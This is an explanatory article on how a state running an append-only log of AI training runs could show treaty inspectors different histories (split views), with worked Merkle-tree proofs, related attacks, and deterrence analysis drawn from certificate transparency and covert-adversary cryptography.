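# Split-view attacks on append-only logs of AI training runs

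## What is a training-run log, and what could it prove to an inspector?

A training-run log is an ordered record of the large computations that produce AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it behaves, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A state that had agreed to limit training could keep a log of it, and inspectors, treaty partners or an international agency could check the log against what they find in the state's data centres. The party that runs a log is its operator, and anyone who checks it is a reader. Engineers can build a log that an operator cannot rewrite undetected, but the operator can still keep two logs and show them to different readers, giving them a split view.

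The argument for keeping training records is that outsiders can see very little without them. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a model trained for social benefit and a model trained for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compared the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge make reactor fuel and bomb material, and where countries have responded since 1970 by making declarations that international inspectors check.

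There is no public sign that any state keeps a training-run log for treaty partners. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In November their leaders reached an understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* could not trace it to any written statement from the talks. As reported, neither step commits the two governments to recording training runs. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding.

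### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so publishing a file's hash ties the publisher to that file without showing it. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. The owner can produce the file a year later, and anyone can hash it and compare.

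A bare hash binds the operator to an entry but does not always keep the entry secret. Suppose a log entry states only how many chips a training run used, a number between 1 and 100,000. A reader can hash all 100,000 candidates on a laptop in about a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator adds a salt, a long random string drawn afresh for each entry. The log then holds H(salt ‖ entry) instead of H(entry), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. With a salt of 256 random bits, the reader would have to guess the salt as well as the number, which is infeasible. To open the commitment, the operator reveals the salt and the entry. A commitment that reveals nothing about its contents until its owner opens it is called a hiding commitment.

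Model weights are much harder to guess than a chip count. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. Shavit put the number of possible values of one slice at far more than 2 to the power of a million, even after rounding every weight to a single bit. Salt therefore matters less for weights, but it can still be needed. A reader with a copy of a published model would recognise the hash of its weights. Shavit also proposed, for other reasons, that every run should start from weights that a known generator derives from a short seed, and anyone who knew the model's architecture could in principle try the seeds one by one. Salting every entry adds little overhead and spares the operator from judging which ones a reader could guess.

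The last ingredient is the digital signature. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A signed statement is hard to disown later, because the signer would have to claim that somebody stole the key. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't show whether it is true.

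### Seven entries and one root

A Merkle tree condenses a log to one hash, so a reader doesn't have to store a separate hash for every entry. Building the tree means hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The example here has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and uses the node names from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates.

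| Node | What the operator hashes to get it |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f, j | entries 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, one each |
| g | a and b |
| h | c and d |
| i | e and f |
| k | g and h |
| l | i and j |
| root | k and l |

With seven entries, entry 6 has no partner on the lowest level, so its hash j joins the tree one level up. Under the specification, the number of entries alone determines the tree's shape.

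If the operator alters entry 2, its hash c changes, which changes h, then k, then the root. To keep the old root, the operator would have to find a different entry with the same hash, which nobody can do. The operator also puts a zero byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without those prefixes, a log of four entries would have the same root as a log whose single entry is the strings g and h written side by side, and an operator could pass one off as the other.

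The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed pair is called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head in certificate logs. A checkpoint takes up well under a kilobyte and gives a reader who keeps it a fixed reference for every entry it covers, whether there are seven or seven million.

A log is append-only if every later version begins with the whole of the earlier version, in the same order. When an eighth entry is added, the operator computes a new root, but the left half of the tree doesn't change. A reader can check the log without having a complete copy. The operator can supply a short list of hashes to show that an entry lies under a given checkpoint (an inclusion proof) or that a later checkpoint only adds to an earlier one (a consistency proof). An operator can still delete an entry, but anyone who kept an old checkpoint covering that entry can detect the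 deletion by asking for a consistency proof.

### The working model: logs of website certificates

Logs of this kind have run in public for more than a decade, and they exist because of a break-in. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate in which a company, the certificate authority, vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many such authorities, so a break-in at any one of them endangers every site. In 2011 intruders got into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves certificates for other people's domains, including one for google.com that attackers used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month when the google.com certificate came to light on 28 August, the Google engineer Laurie wrote in *Certificate Transparency*. Investigators counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates,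 and Laurie thought the full number might never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of them all. Some of its servers were missing parts of their logs, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported at the time. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

The remedy was to move the record out of the issuer's control. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described a system of public append-only logs for certificates, and browser makers later enforced its use. The system depends on three parties.

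- The log accepts a certificate from anyone who submits it, provided that the certificate traces back to an authority the log recognises. It returns a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to add the certificate to the tree.
- Monitors ask each log for its new entries and look for certificates that should not exist. A bank, for example, can watch for certificates in its own name that it never requested.
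- The client is the browser. Chrome has insisted on evidence of logging for all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since February 2025. An authority that skips the logs ends up with a certificate that those browsers reject.

An issuer can still create a rogue certificate under this scheme, but the certificate is useless unless the issuer also files it where the victim can find it. The seven-entry tree comes from the 2021 specification, which never displaced the 2013 version in practice, although both use the same tree. In the 2021 version, Laurie and colleagues remark that the mechanism would work for any binary data, given some rule for what may be logged. For training runs, that rule could require a signature from a chip that the treaty partners have registered.

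Some features of the certificate system do not carry over to a treaty. Certificates are public, so a monitor can read them, whereas a state would want to log salted commitments, which a monitor can count but cannot read until the state opens them. A browser can also refuse an unlogged certificate, but no client software refuses a model from an unlogged run, which works exactly as well as one from a logged run.

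The largest difference is who runs the log. In the certificate system, the suspect is the certificate authority, and someone else usually runs the log. Some authorities do run logs, but Chrome requires timestamps from at least two logs. The state under inspection would probably run a treaty log. The entries would originate in that state's own data centres, some of which may have no outside connection, and their timing alone would show a rival when and how hard the state was working. An inspectorate could run the log instead. Shavit sketched a version in which each chip sends its records to a server that the inspectors trust and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges them. This would enforce logging, as the browser does on the web. It would also let a foreign server halt a country's chips, which few governments seem likely to accept. If the state runs the log itself, it would hold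 the main record of its own conduct, roughly as DigiNotar did in 2011, though the record would be far better protected against tampering.

Machine learning already has some transparency logs, but they serve another purpose. Sigstore, an open-source signing service with a public log, lets developers record signatures on the files of a finished model. Users can then check that nobody has tampered with their download. The signature does not show what computation produced the files.

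### What the entries would record

Most proposals for recording training runs go back to Shavit's design, in which firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, interrupts the chip's work at random moments. If the owner knew the schedule, they could swap in fake weights just before each interruption. The chip copies its slice of the weights to storage under the owner's control and computes a hash of the copy. It then writes the hash into memory that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to the inspectors' server. Months later an inspector picks chips at random, reads the stored hashes and asks the owner for the saved weights, which will match the hashes only if they haven't been changed.

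A slice of weights means little by itself, so the owner must also explain where it came from by providing a training transcript, which records the run's settings (including its random seed), the training data in the order of use, and a series of intermediate weights. Re-running all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so Shavit borrowed a method called Proof-of-Learning. The inspector picks a few segments, starts each from one set of recorded weights, repeats the next stretch of training on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next recorded set. The match is only approximate because small hardware effects make identical runs drift apart. The owner would hand over only hashes of the transcript in advance, then reveal the data behind them inside a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from any network.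 The scheme is vulnerable to forged transcripts, since published attacks can fool the original Proof-of-Learning checks and Shavit left a provably secure version for treaty use to future work.

One of his suggestions shows why the order of entries matters. At the start of a run, the owner would commit to the settings and the training data, and the chip would record the hash of that commitment before it recorded any weights. To pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one, the owner would have to invent a transcript that ends in the weights the chip captured. Nobody knows those weights at the start, so the owner could not forge the transcript in time to commit to it. This method fails when the training data does not exist beforehand, as in forms of reinforcement learning where the model generates its own data during the run.

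Other proposals would log how much computing was done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, inspectors confirm the registry by re-running parts of the declared work, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million of them, the remaining question is what anyone could have trained with the other 300,000. Scher and Thiergart thought even this last step non-trivial for most ways of classifying what chips do, and they called the mutually trusted computing that re-running requires "a tall order".

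*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state described its declared uses of computing accurately, and that it had no undeclared ones. The paper lists six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A log helps mainly with the first task, by giving inspectors a fixed set of declarations to test.

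*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. The ratings for the mechanisms that would feed a log are discouraging for a treaty that would need to use them today.

| Possible log entry | What an inspector would check it against | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a weight snapshot | The hash on a sampled chip and the weights behind it | Needs research; no working prototype (Ansari) |
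| Hash of a training transcript | A partial re-run in a trusted cluster | Needs research (Ansari); the clusters are still to be built (Baker and colleagues) |
| Computing used per run | Counters on the chip | Needs research (Ansari) |
| List of chips that the state owns | Serial numbers found on site | Registry near-term, physical inspection possible now (Ansari) |

Ansari passed on an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip counters, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. He noted that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues were more hopeful about the long term, because they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they too considered the technology immature, and expected states to be able to circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based methods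 until research had advanced a good deal. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart, writing a year earlier, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they covered needed years of work before they could be used, and suggested that physical access to data centres could often substitute for missing technology.

Hash trees and signed checkpoints have worked at the scale of the web for years. The missing pieces are in the chips, the clusters and the tests for forged transcripts, so a state could start a log long before anyone could trust its entries.

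### What the log settles and what it leaves open

Suppose an inspector receives a checkpoint in March that covers seven log entries. In September she opens a randomly chosen chip, finds a hash in its protected memory, and asks the state to account for it. The state produces entry 4 and an inclusion proof that leads to the March root. She knows that this entry existed by March, that it was the fifth in the log (counting from zero), and that nobody has altered it since. If the state cannot produce a matching entry, she has found a chip that did something that is missing from the log, and she can show the chip to others.

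The log does not prove to the inspector that the entry is true, because a state can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one and the hash would not reveal the difference. It also does not prove when the training happened, since the operator may have written the entry weeks after the run. To check the content, she depends on the re-run and on whatever other tests the inspectorate has. The log helps with these checks indirectly, because the state has to commit to the entry before it learns which chips she will open or which tests she will apply. Shavit pointed out that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in its nuclear work.

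The log also cannot prove that it is complete, because omitting a run leaves no gap in the hash tree. Shavit noted that if companies voluntarily published hashed transcripts of their large runs, the hashes would not prove that they had no other runs. Evidence of omitted runs has to come from outside the log, and in Shavit's design it comes from sampling chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that has worked on a forbidden run for 30 days has about a 95 percent chance of holding at least one trace of it. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine if an owner of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips exceeded a limit of roughly 10²⁵ operations and then did the same amount of computing again over a year. They would need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching one that took part. This sampling covers only chips that inspectors know about,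 and hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features that the scheme relies on.

Each assurance the inspector gets applies only to the checkpoint she holds. She cannot tell from it whether the treaty partner's team or the international agency received the same one in March. Laurie and colleagues acknowledged in the certificate specification that a misbehaving log can show inconsistent views to different clients and that their auditing methods do not detect this, so everyone must treat each log as a trusted third party. A state that others are inspecting because they do not trust it cannot fill that role.

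## How could a state show different training histories to different inspectors?

A state that runs its own log holds the only key that can sign the log's checkpoints, and the mathematics doesn't stop it from signing two that conflict. It could give one to an inspector from one country and the other to an inspector from a second country. Both checkpoints would carry valid signatures, but no single append-only history could have produced both. This situation is a split view, and signing the incompatible checkpoints is equivocation. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, call it a split-world attack, and Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, calls it a partition attack.

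### Two sites under one cap

Suppose a treaty caps each member's training at 10 units of computing a year. State A uses 8 units at each of its two large data centres, X and Y, for a total of 16, which is 6 over the cap. Partner B has the right to inspect site X, and partner C has the same right at site Y. Assume that each inspection reveals the site's true figure and that each partner learns about the other site only from the log.

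If State A keeps only one log, it has to settle on one figure for each site. Whatever it picks, it gives itself away.

| Figures in the single log | Total | What B finds at X | What C finds at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 8, Y = 8 | 16, over the cap | 8, as logged | 8, as logged |
| X = 8, Y = 1 | 9 | 8, as logged | 8, but the log has 1 |
| X = 1, Y = 8 | 9 | 8, but the log has 1 | 8, as logged |
| X = 5, Y = 5 | 10 | 8, but the log has 5 | 8, but the log has 5 |

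Partner B will accept only a log with 8 units at X, and partner C only one with 8 units at Y. That makes 16 units in total, so a log that stays within the cap must leave out at least 6, each from a site that one of the partners can enter.

With two logs, the state can put each false figure at a site that the log's reader cannot inspect. It shows B, which can visit only X, a log with 8 units at X and 1 at Y. It shows C, which can visit only Y, a log with 1 unit at X and 8 at Y. Each partner sees a total of 9, which is under the cap, and finds the logged figure at the site it visits.

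1. It keeps an honest log for a while. The log has four entries from earlier years, and both partners hold a checkpoint for them. In the notation of the seven-entry tree, the root of these four entries is k.
2. At the end of the year it writes two versions of the next two entries, one version for each partner.
3. It hashes both versions. Both trees contain k, but node i, which sits beside k and covers the two new entries, comes out differently in each. The two roots therefore differ as well.
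4. It signs both roots with the same key. Each checkpoint gives the log's size as six entries.
5. From then on, it answers every request from B out of B's tree and every request from C out of C's tree.

Neither partner can find anything wrong by itself. If either asks for a consistency proof back to the four-entry checkpoint, the state can supply a valid one, because both partners' trees begin with those four entries. As Treitz points out, the check only shows that the log agrees with what the same reader saw before.

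Creating the second tree takes only a few extra hashes and one extra signature, but the state then has to maintain two branches for as long as B and C remain readers, because no later tree can begin with both versions of the disputed entries. It must extend each branch plausibly and never answer B from C's branch. The people who do this work will know about the deception, and could report it if the treaty has a whistleblower programme.

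A state can cheat more as the number of isolated partners grows. For example, a state might have five sites and five partners, each allowed into a different site. The state uses 9 units at every site, but it shows each partner a log with 9 units at that partner's site and a quarter of a unit at each of the other four. Every partner sees a total of 10, while the true total is 45. Each new inspecting country that keeps its findings to itself gives the state another site where it can hide most of its use from the other partners, so adding inspectors does not strengthen the treaty as it normally would.

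### Governments and their own citizens

Chuat and colleagues illustrated the attack on web certificate logs with a government that intercepts its own citizens' web traffic. The government obtains a fraudulent certificate for, say, a foreign email service from a certificate authority that it runs or can pressure. Browsers require evidence that a certificate was logged, so the government also needs a log operator to cooperate. The operator puts the certificate in a tree that only the victims see, and shows the email company's monitor a tree without it. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private database lookups, describes the same arrangement as two copies of one log, copy A for clients and copy B for monitors. If a victim's browser asked for an inclusion proof, it would get a valid one, and the monitor would find nothing to report.

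Chuat and colleagues had some grounds for the worry. They cited reports from Turkey and France that trusted intermediate authorities had issued unauthorised certificates, although those cases did not involve a log. Kent (2018), in *Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency*, a draft for the internet's main standards body, named criminals and nation states as the principal adversaries. Kent expected that a state might run or influence a certificate authority, or break into one in another country, and might also compromise a log to hide entries from selected readers.

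A government could target one person, or it could target a whole population by intercepting all traffic at the border, so that everyone inside the country sees one tree and everyone outside sees another. Chuat and colleagues argued that even an attack on a whole population would probably be detected if a single citizen travelled abroad with a phone that had collected checkpoints at home, then connected to a web server that compares them. This assumes that enough browsers and servers take part. They inferred it from the design, and their simulation of web traffic measured how checkpoints spread, not how often an attack would fail.

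A treaty inspector collects a checkpoint in State A and takes it home, where State A cannot interfere. While she is still in the country, her messages may run through equipment that the state controls. *Fortress* (2026), a paper on auditing a server without an outside bulletin board, calls the general problem circular because, if users compare notes through the server they are trying to audit, its operator can change the notes on the way. Kent similarly warned that comparison can fail if a targeted user has no way to exchange information with trustworthy partners. Treaty partners can largely avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints after their teams return, though this causes some delay.

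In other respects State A has an easier job than the government on the web. Firefox, Safari and Brave, like Chrome, require timestamps from at least two logs, according to Treitz, so the government would need the operators of more than one log to cooperate. A treaty log has one operator. The government also may not know who owns the devices it has to deceive, whereas State A has only a handful of readers and usually knows in advance who they are and when they will arrive.

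### Near relatives of the attack

State A can also show readers different training histories without forking the log in this way. The methods differ in whether they leave two contradictory checkpoints.

A state can hide recent log entries from a new inspector without forging anything, by showing it an old checkpoint. Suppose the log has four entries in March and six in June, and a new partner, D, sends its first team in September. The state gives that team the March checkpoint, so D doesn't learn about the two latest entries. Everything D sees is genuine, and a single append-only history explains both the March and June checkpoints, so this is not a split view in the strict sense. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes the equivalent for software updates, called a freeze attack, in which a server offers an outdated version with known security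 holes instead of the repaired one.

Expiry dates limit the damage. Debian, the Linux distribution that Hof and Carle studied, publishes a signed release file that is valid for two weeks. Operators of certificate logs promise to add each certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours, and they may serve a checkpoint as old as that period. Laurie and colleagues calculated that a rogue certificate could therefore be in use for twice the delay, or about two days, before anyone could audit it. Dates also make a freeze riskier for the operator. If State A signs the four-entry checkpoint again in September with a September date, it claims that the log has shrunk since June. In Chuat and colleagues' scheme, every participant checks for this contradiction and for two checkpoints of the same size with different roots.

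A state can do more harm if it learns which parts of a training run an audit will check before it has to commit to a record of that run. Re-running randomly chosen segments of a declared run works as a check only if the state has fixed all the snapshots before the draw. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing a provider that trains a model for someone else, assumes that the provider finishes training and posts its commitments on a blockchain before the random draw.

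An inspection can fail if the inspector reveals which segments she will test before she holds the checkpoint. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the state has faked 20. An inspector who already holds the checkpoint and tests five random segments has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If she instead sends her five choices first and receives the checkpoint with the answers, the state can train those five segments properly, fill the other 95 with anything, and sign a new tree built around them. She will find no fault. This works on any reader who doesn't yet hold a checkpoint that covers the run. If another partner does hold one, the new tree contradicts it and the state has created a split view. If nobody does, there is no earlier signature to compare with the new one.

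State A might also sign a receipt for B's team in November, promising to log a run that is still under way, and then never add the entry. Treitz calls this the omission attack. The receipt is the counterpart of a certificate log's signed timestamp. Partners B and C could compare every checkpoint they receive and find them identical. The receipt is the evidence of the omission, but it is useful only if B's staff keep it and later ask for an inclusion proof. The same formal analysis found that systematically checking receipts removes the need to assume that a certificate log is honest, whereas having readers exchange checkpoints does not.

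The browsers that Treitz examined do not ask logs for these proofs, for reasons of privacy and efficiency, although Google runs a monitor that checks timestamps sent in by Chrome users who have opted in. People can also dispute whether a log made a promise at all. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported finding certificate log entries whose timestamps implied that the operator had added them too late. The operator replied that it had never returned signed timestamps for them to the submitters, and Chrome's rule covers only certificates for which the log has issued a timestamp. A treaty that relied on receipts would have to require that the inspector be given one before leaving.

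Finally, the state could run two logs with different keys and give each partner the key to one of them. Each log would be consistent, and neither key would ever sign two conflicting checkpoints. Partners who compared checkpoints could notice that the keys differ, but the state could claim that the logs cover different things. Kent noted that even in the certificate system it is unclear how a monitor learns about all the relevant logs, including new ones. A treaty can mostly prevent this, with little effort, by printing a single public key in an annex and refusing to recognise any other. Conversely, a thief could copy the key and pose as the log, and Kent pointed out that this may be hard to distinguish from a split view.

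### Runs that never reach the log

The state can also leave a run out of every version of the log. In the invented example, State A could use 8 units at X, 1 unit at Y, and another 8 at a third site, Z, that neither partner knows about. It would then show everybody the same log, with X = 8 and Y = 1. Partners B and C could visit their sites, swap every checkpoint and have any number of independent parties confirm them, and all the figures would match even though the state had used 17 units. Kent makes the same point about certificates. If nobody submits a certificate to a log, it makes no difference whether the log is run honestly.

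Defences against split views don't help with site Z, because the only false statement readers have received is that the log is complete, and no reader can contradict it from their own copy of the log. To find Z, the partners need evidence from outside the log.

To hide a training site from inspectors, a state has to conceal thousands of chips, their power supply and the people who run them. Forking a log takes only a second tree and some discipline, but it works only if the log's readers have separate access to the sites. A split view therefore suits a state whose large data centres are too well known to hide. A state that can hide a site easily has little reason to fork its log, and a treaty that made forking impossible would push a determined cheat towards hiding sites instead.

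Hof and Carle describe an attack that falls between the two. The attacker logs a malicious version of a program correctly, sends it to a single victim and immediately publishes a clean version for everyone else. The log is accurate and complete, but hardly anyone has a reason to inspect the malicious version. They propose releasing versions on a fixed schedule so that an extra one stands out. A treaty log would be more vulnerable to this attack, since partners would see the contents of only the entries they asked the state to open.

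### When a split view is worth the trouble

The attack needs at least two readers who do not share what they see. If one partner inspected both X and Y, both teams would report to the same ministry, which would add 8 and 8. Even if the teams had inspected different things, the ministry would have two checkpoints of the same size with different roots. Under a treaty between two countries, each has only one inspecting partner, so it can show different logs to different inspectors only if that partner's agencies do not share their findings.

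Even when a state has only one partner, it can show different histories to that partner's successive inspection teams if each new team starts without its predecessor's checkpoint. The state can show each team an old checkpoint, or a new history designed around the questions that team has come to ask. The remedy is for each incoming team to bring its predecessor's checkpoint, which can be carried in a notebook.

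Secrecy rules also help the cheater. State A might insist on separate agreements with B and C that bar each from disclosing anything it learns. B then cannot tell C that the log it was shown has 1 unit at Y. B and C could still safely compare roots, because the root of a tree of salted entries reveals nothing about the entries. But a confidentiality clause drafted without split views in mind might well cover everything A hands over, including checkpoints.

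The state must also know in advance which reader will visit which site. Suppose B and C could each enter either site, and each drew its site by lot after receiving its checkpoint. B would discover the lie if it drew Y, where its log shows only 1 unit, and C would discover the false figure in its log if it drew X. Each has an even chance of drawing the site that exposes the lie, so State A would escape detection by both only one time in four. If it showed both partners the same false log, with 8 units at X and 1 at Y, it would escape only if both drew X, which also happens one time in four. A forked log is therefore better for the state than a single false one only when the state can match each version to a visit it already knows about.

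### The chance and the cost of detection

Whether State A would try any of this depends on what it expects to happen if it fails. Cryptographers traditionally plan for one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious party may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell introduced an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They believed this described many "business, financial, political and diplomatic settings", where exposure brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation, but they did not test that belief against any government's record.

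Their paper concerns parties who compute a joint result from private data, but the central definition also suits a treaty. A procedure has a deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, if

Pr[honest parties detect the cheating] ≥ ε × Pr[cheating succeeds],

apart from a negligible error. The right-hand side takes account of how often a party cheats, because honest parties cannot catch someone in 50 percent of all runs if that person cheats in only 1 percent of them. One of their protocols has the first party prepare two encrypted copies of a program, and the second party open one at random to check it before using the other. Somebody who tampers with one copy then faces an even chance of detection, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The definition does not stop a cheater from succeeding, and only guarantees a known risk.

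In State A's case, ε is the chance that B or C discovers the fork. If they visit fixed sites and never compare checkpoints, ε is zero and no penalty, however large, will deter A. If they choose their sites at random, ε is 3/4. Let G be what A gains from the extra training and L what it loses if a partner catches it. If detection wiped out the gain, cheating would benefit A on average whenever (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. At an ε of 3/4, a loss of more than a third of the gain would be enough to deter A.

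Detection would usually come too late to wipe out the gain, though. By the time C opens the chips at Y, the state has trained its model and can keep a copy. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G is greater than εL, so the loss has to be at least four thirds of the gain to deter it. Aumann and Lindell drew the same distinction between the strictest version of their definition, in which a cheater who gets caught learns nothing, and a weaker one, in which it may keep what it learned. A treaty log can offer only the weaker kind of protection unless inspectors catch the state during the run.

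Aumann and Lindell accepted that some parties will weigh the risk against the benefit and cheat anyway. A government that expected one more large run to give it a lasting lead over its rivals might value G so highly that no realistic penalty would outweigh it. The penalty is also less certain than for certificate logs. Kent expected browser makers and honest certificate authorities to stop relying on a log that repeatedly misbehaved, which they can do by moving to other logs. B and C cannot replace State A as the keeper of records about its data centres, so any penalty would have to come from governments willing to impose it.

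Under Aumann and Lindell's weakest definition, a cheater can look at the other parties' private data before deciding whether cheating seems worthwhile, which they considered undesirable. State A could do this if it knew the inspection schedule before it signed its checkpoints. It could keep an honest log in years when the visits were unpredictable and fork it in a year when they were fixed. Partners can prevent this by collecting the checkpoint before they draw the sites to inspect.

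They required that the procedure never accuse an honest party, since a real cheater could then blame a fault in the procedure. Their basic definition does allow the others to treat a party that stops responding as a cheater, on the grounds that an honest party could save its state to disk and restart after a crash. They also offered a milder version that excuses honest failures, but it was harder to achieve efficiently. A treaty would face the same choice if State A's log server went offline just after C had asked for a proof, and it would need a rule for how long an outage can last before the partners count it as a refusal.

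## What do consistency proofs catch, and why does a split view pass them?

State A can show partners B and C different logs and still give each of them valid inclusion proofs for single entries and valid consistency proofs for the log's growth. The arithmetic a reader does to check each proof shows why.

The rules and the seven-entry tree come from Laurie and colleagues. In the tree, a to f and j are the hashes of single entries; g, h and i each cover a pair of entries; k covers entries 0 to 3; and l covers entries 4 to 6. H(g, h) is the hash of the one-byte prefix for pairs, followed by g and then h.

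### Finding one entry under the root

To build an inclusion proof for an entry, the operator splits the list of entries at the largest power of two smaller than its length. It records the hash of the part that does not contain the entry, then repeats this on the other part until only the entry is left. The proof is the list of these hashes in reverse order.

To build the proof for entry 4, the operator splits the seven entries after the first four and records k. It splits the remaining three after the first two and records j, then splits those two and records f. The proof is [f, j, k].

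The reader already has the entry, its salt and the checkpoint. She hashes the entry to get e, her running hash, and then proceeds as follows.

1. She sets one counter to the entry's number and a second to the number of the last entry, here 4 and 6.
2. She takes the next hash from the proof. If the first counter is odd, or the two counters are equal, she joins the new hash to the left of her running hash. Otherwise she joins it to the right. She hashes the pair, and the result is her new running hash.
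3. If the counters were equal and even, she halves both until they are odd. Then, in every case, she halves both once, dropping any remainder.
4. When the proof runs out, she accepts it if the second counter is zero and her running hash equals the root in the checkpoint. If the second counter reaches zero while hashes remain, she rejects the proof.

| Hash from the proof | Counters | Side | New running hash |
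|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 and 6 | Right | H(e, f) = i |
| j | 2 and 3 | Right | H(i, j) = l |
| k | 1 and 1 | Left | H(k, l) = root |

The proof for entry 6 is shorter. That entry has no partner on the lowest level, so two hashes, i and k, are enough.

### From three entries to seven

Suppose the reader collected a checkpoint in March, when the log had three entries, and another in September, when it had seven. The root in March was H(g, c), because entry 2 had no partner yet. She wants to know whether the September log begins with the same three entries.

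The operator again cuts the longer log at the largest power of two below its length. If all the old entries lie in the first part, it writes down the hash of the second part and repeats the process on the first. If the old entries reach into the second part, both trees contain the whole first part, so it writes down the hash of the first part and repeats the process on the second. It stops when the remaining part holds only old entries, and writes down the hash of that part. It can leave out this final hash if it is the old root, which the reader already has.

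When the old log has three entries and the new log has seven, the first cut gives l. The second cut divides entries 0 to 3 in half and gives g, because the old log reaches into the second half. The third cut separates entry 2 from entry 3 and gives d. Entry 2 remains and gives c, so the proof is [c, d, g, l].

The reader now keeps two running hashes, one for the old root and one for the new.

1. She sets her counters to one less than each log's size, here 2 and 6. While the first counter is odd, she halves both.
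2. She starts both running hashes at the first hash in the proof. If the old size is a power of two, she starts them at the old root, which the operator left out.
3. For each further hash, she looks at the counters. If the first is odd, or the two are equal, she joins the hash to the left of both running hashes. Otherwise she joins it to the right of the new running hash and leaves the old one alone. She halves the counters as in an inclusion proof.
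4. She accepts if the old running hash equals the March root, the new one equals the September root, and the second counter is zero.

| Hash from the proof | Counters | Old running hash | New running hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 and 6 | c | c |
| d | 2 and 6 | c | H(c, d) = h |
| g | 1 and 3 | H(g, c) = March root | H(g, h) = k |
| l | 0 and 1 | unchanged | H(k, l) = September root |

She has rebuilt both roots, using c and g in each. She never saw entries 0 to 6 and doesn't need them.

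For a log of n entries, an inclusion proof has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes and a consistency proof at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the log adds only one hash to each limit. For a million entries, the limits are 20 and 21 hashes, or 640 and 672 bytes with SHA-256.

A training-run log could well reach that size. In Shavit's example, each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average. If 100,000 chips did this and each snapshot became an entry, the log would gain about 3.65 million entries a year. A consistency proof at the end of the first year would need at most 23 hashes. A partner could also keep the hash of every entry, about 117 megabytes a year, and rebuild each root from the full list. Laurie and colleagues give an algorithm for this too. Readers of a treaty log can therefore do without consistency proofs, but the proofs are more convenient for an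 inspector who has only a checkpoint and a poor connection.

### Why a false proof needs a collision

Work on log security usually defines guarantees by what an attacker cannot do. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) calls a log append-only if it is hard to produce a valid consistency proof between two checkpoints when the earlier list of entries is not the beginning of the later one. Membership security, the matching property for inclusion proofs, means that it is hard to produce a valid proof for an entry that isn't in the log.

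Suppose the operator altered one of the first three entries after the March checkpoint. To find four hashes that the reader would still accept as a consistency proof between the March and September checkpoints, the operator would have to break the hash function.

The reader has checked that H(g, c), computed from the g and c in the proof, equals the March root. The operator computed that root from the March tree's g and c, so the pair in the proof must be the same pair, unless the operator has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. The reader has also checked that the same g and c lead up through h, k and l to the September root. By the same reasoning, applied at each level from the root down, they must also be the g and c of the September tree. The two trees therefore share g and c, and must have the same three entries underneath unless there is a collision lower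 down. But the operator altered one of those entries, so it must have found a collision somewhere, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

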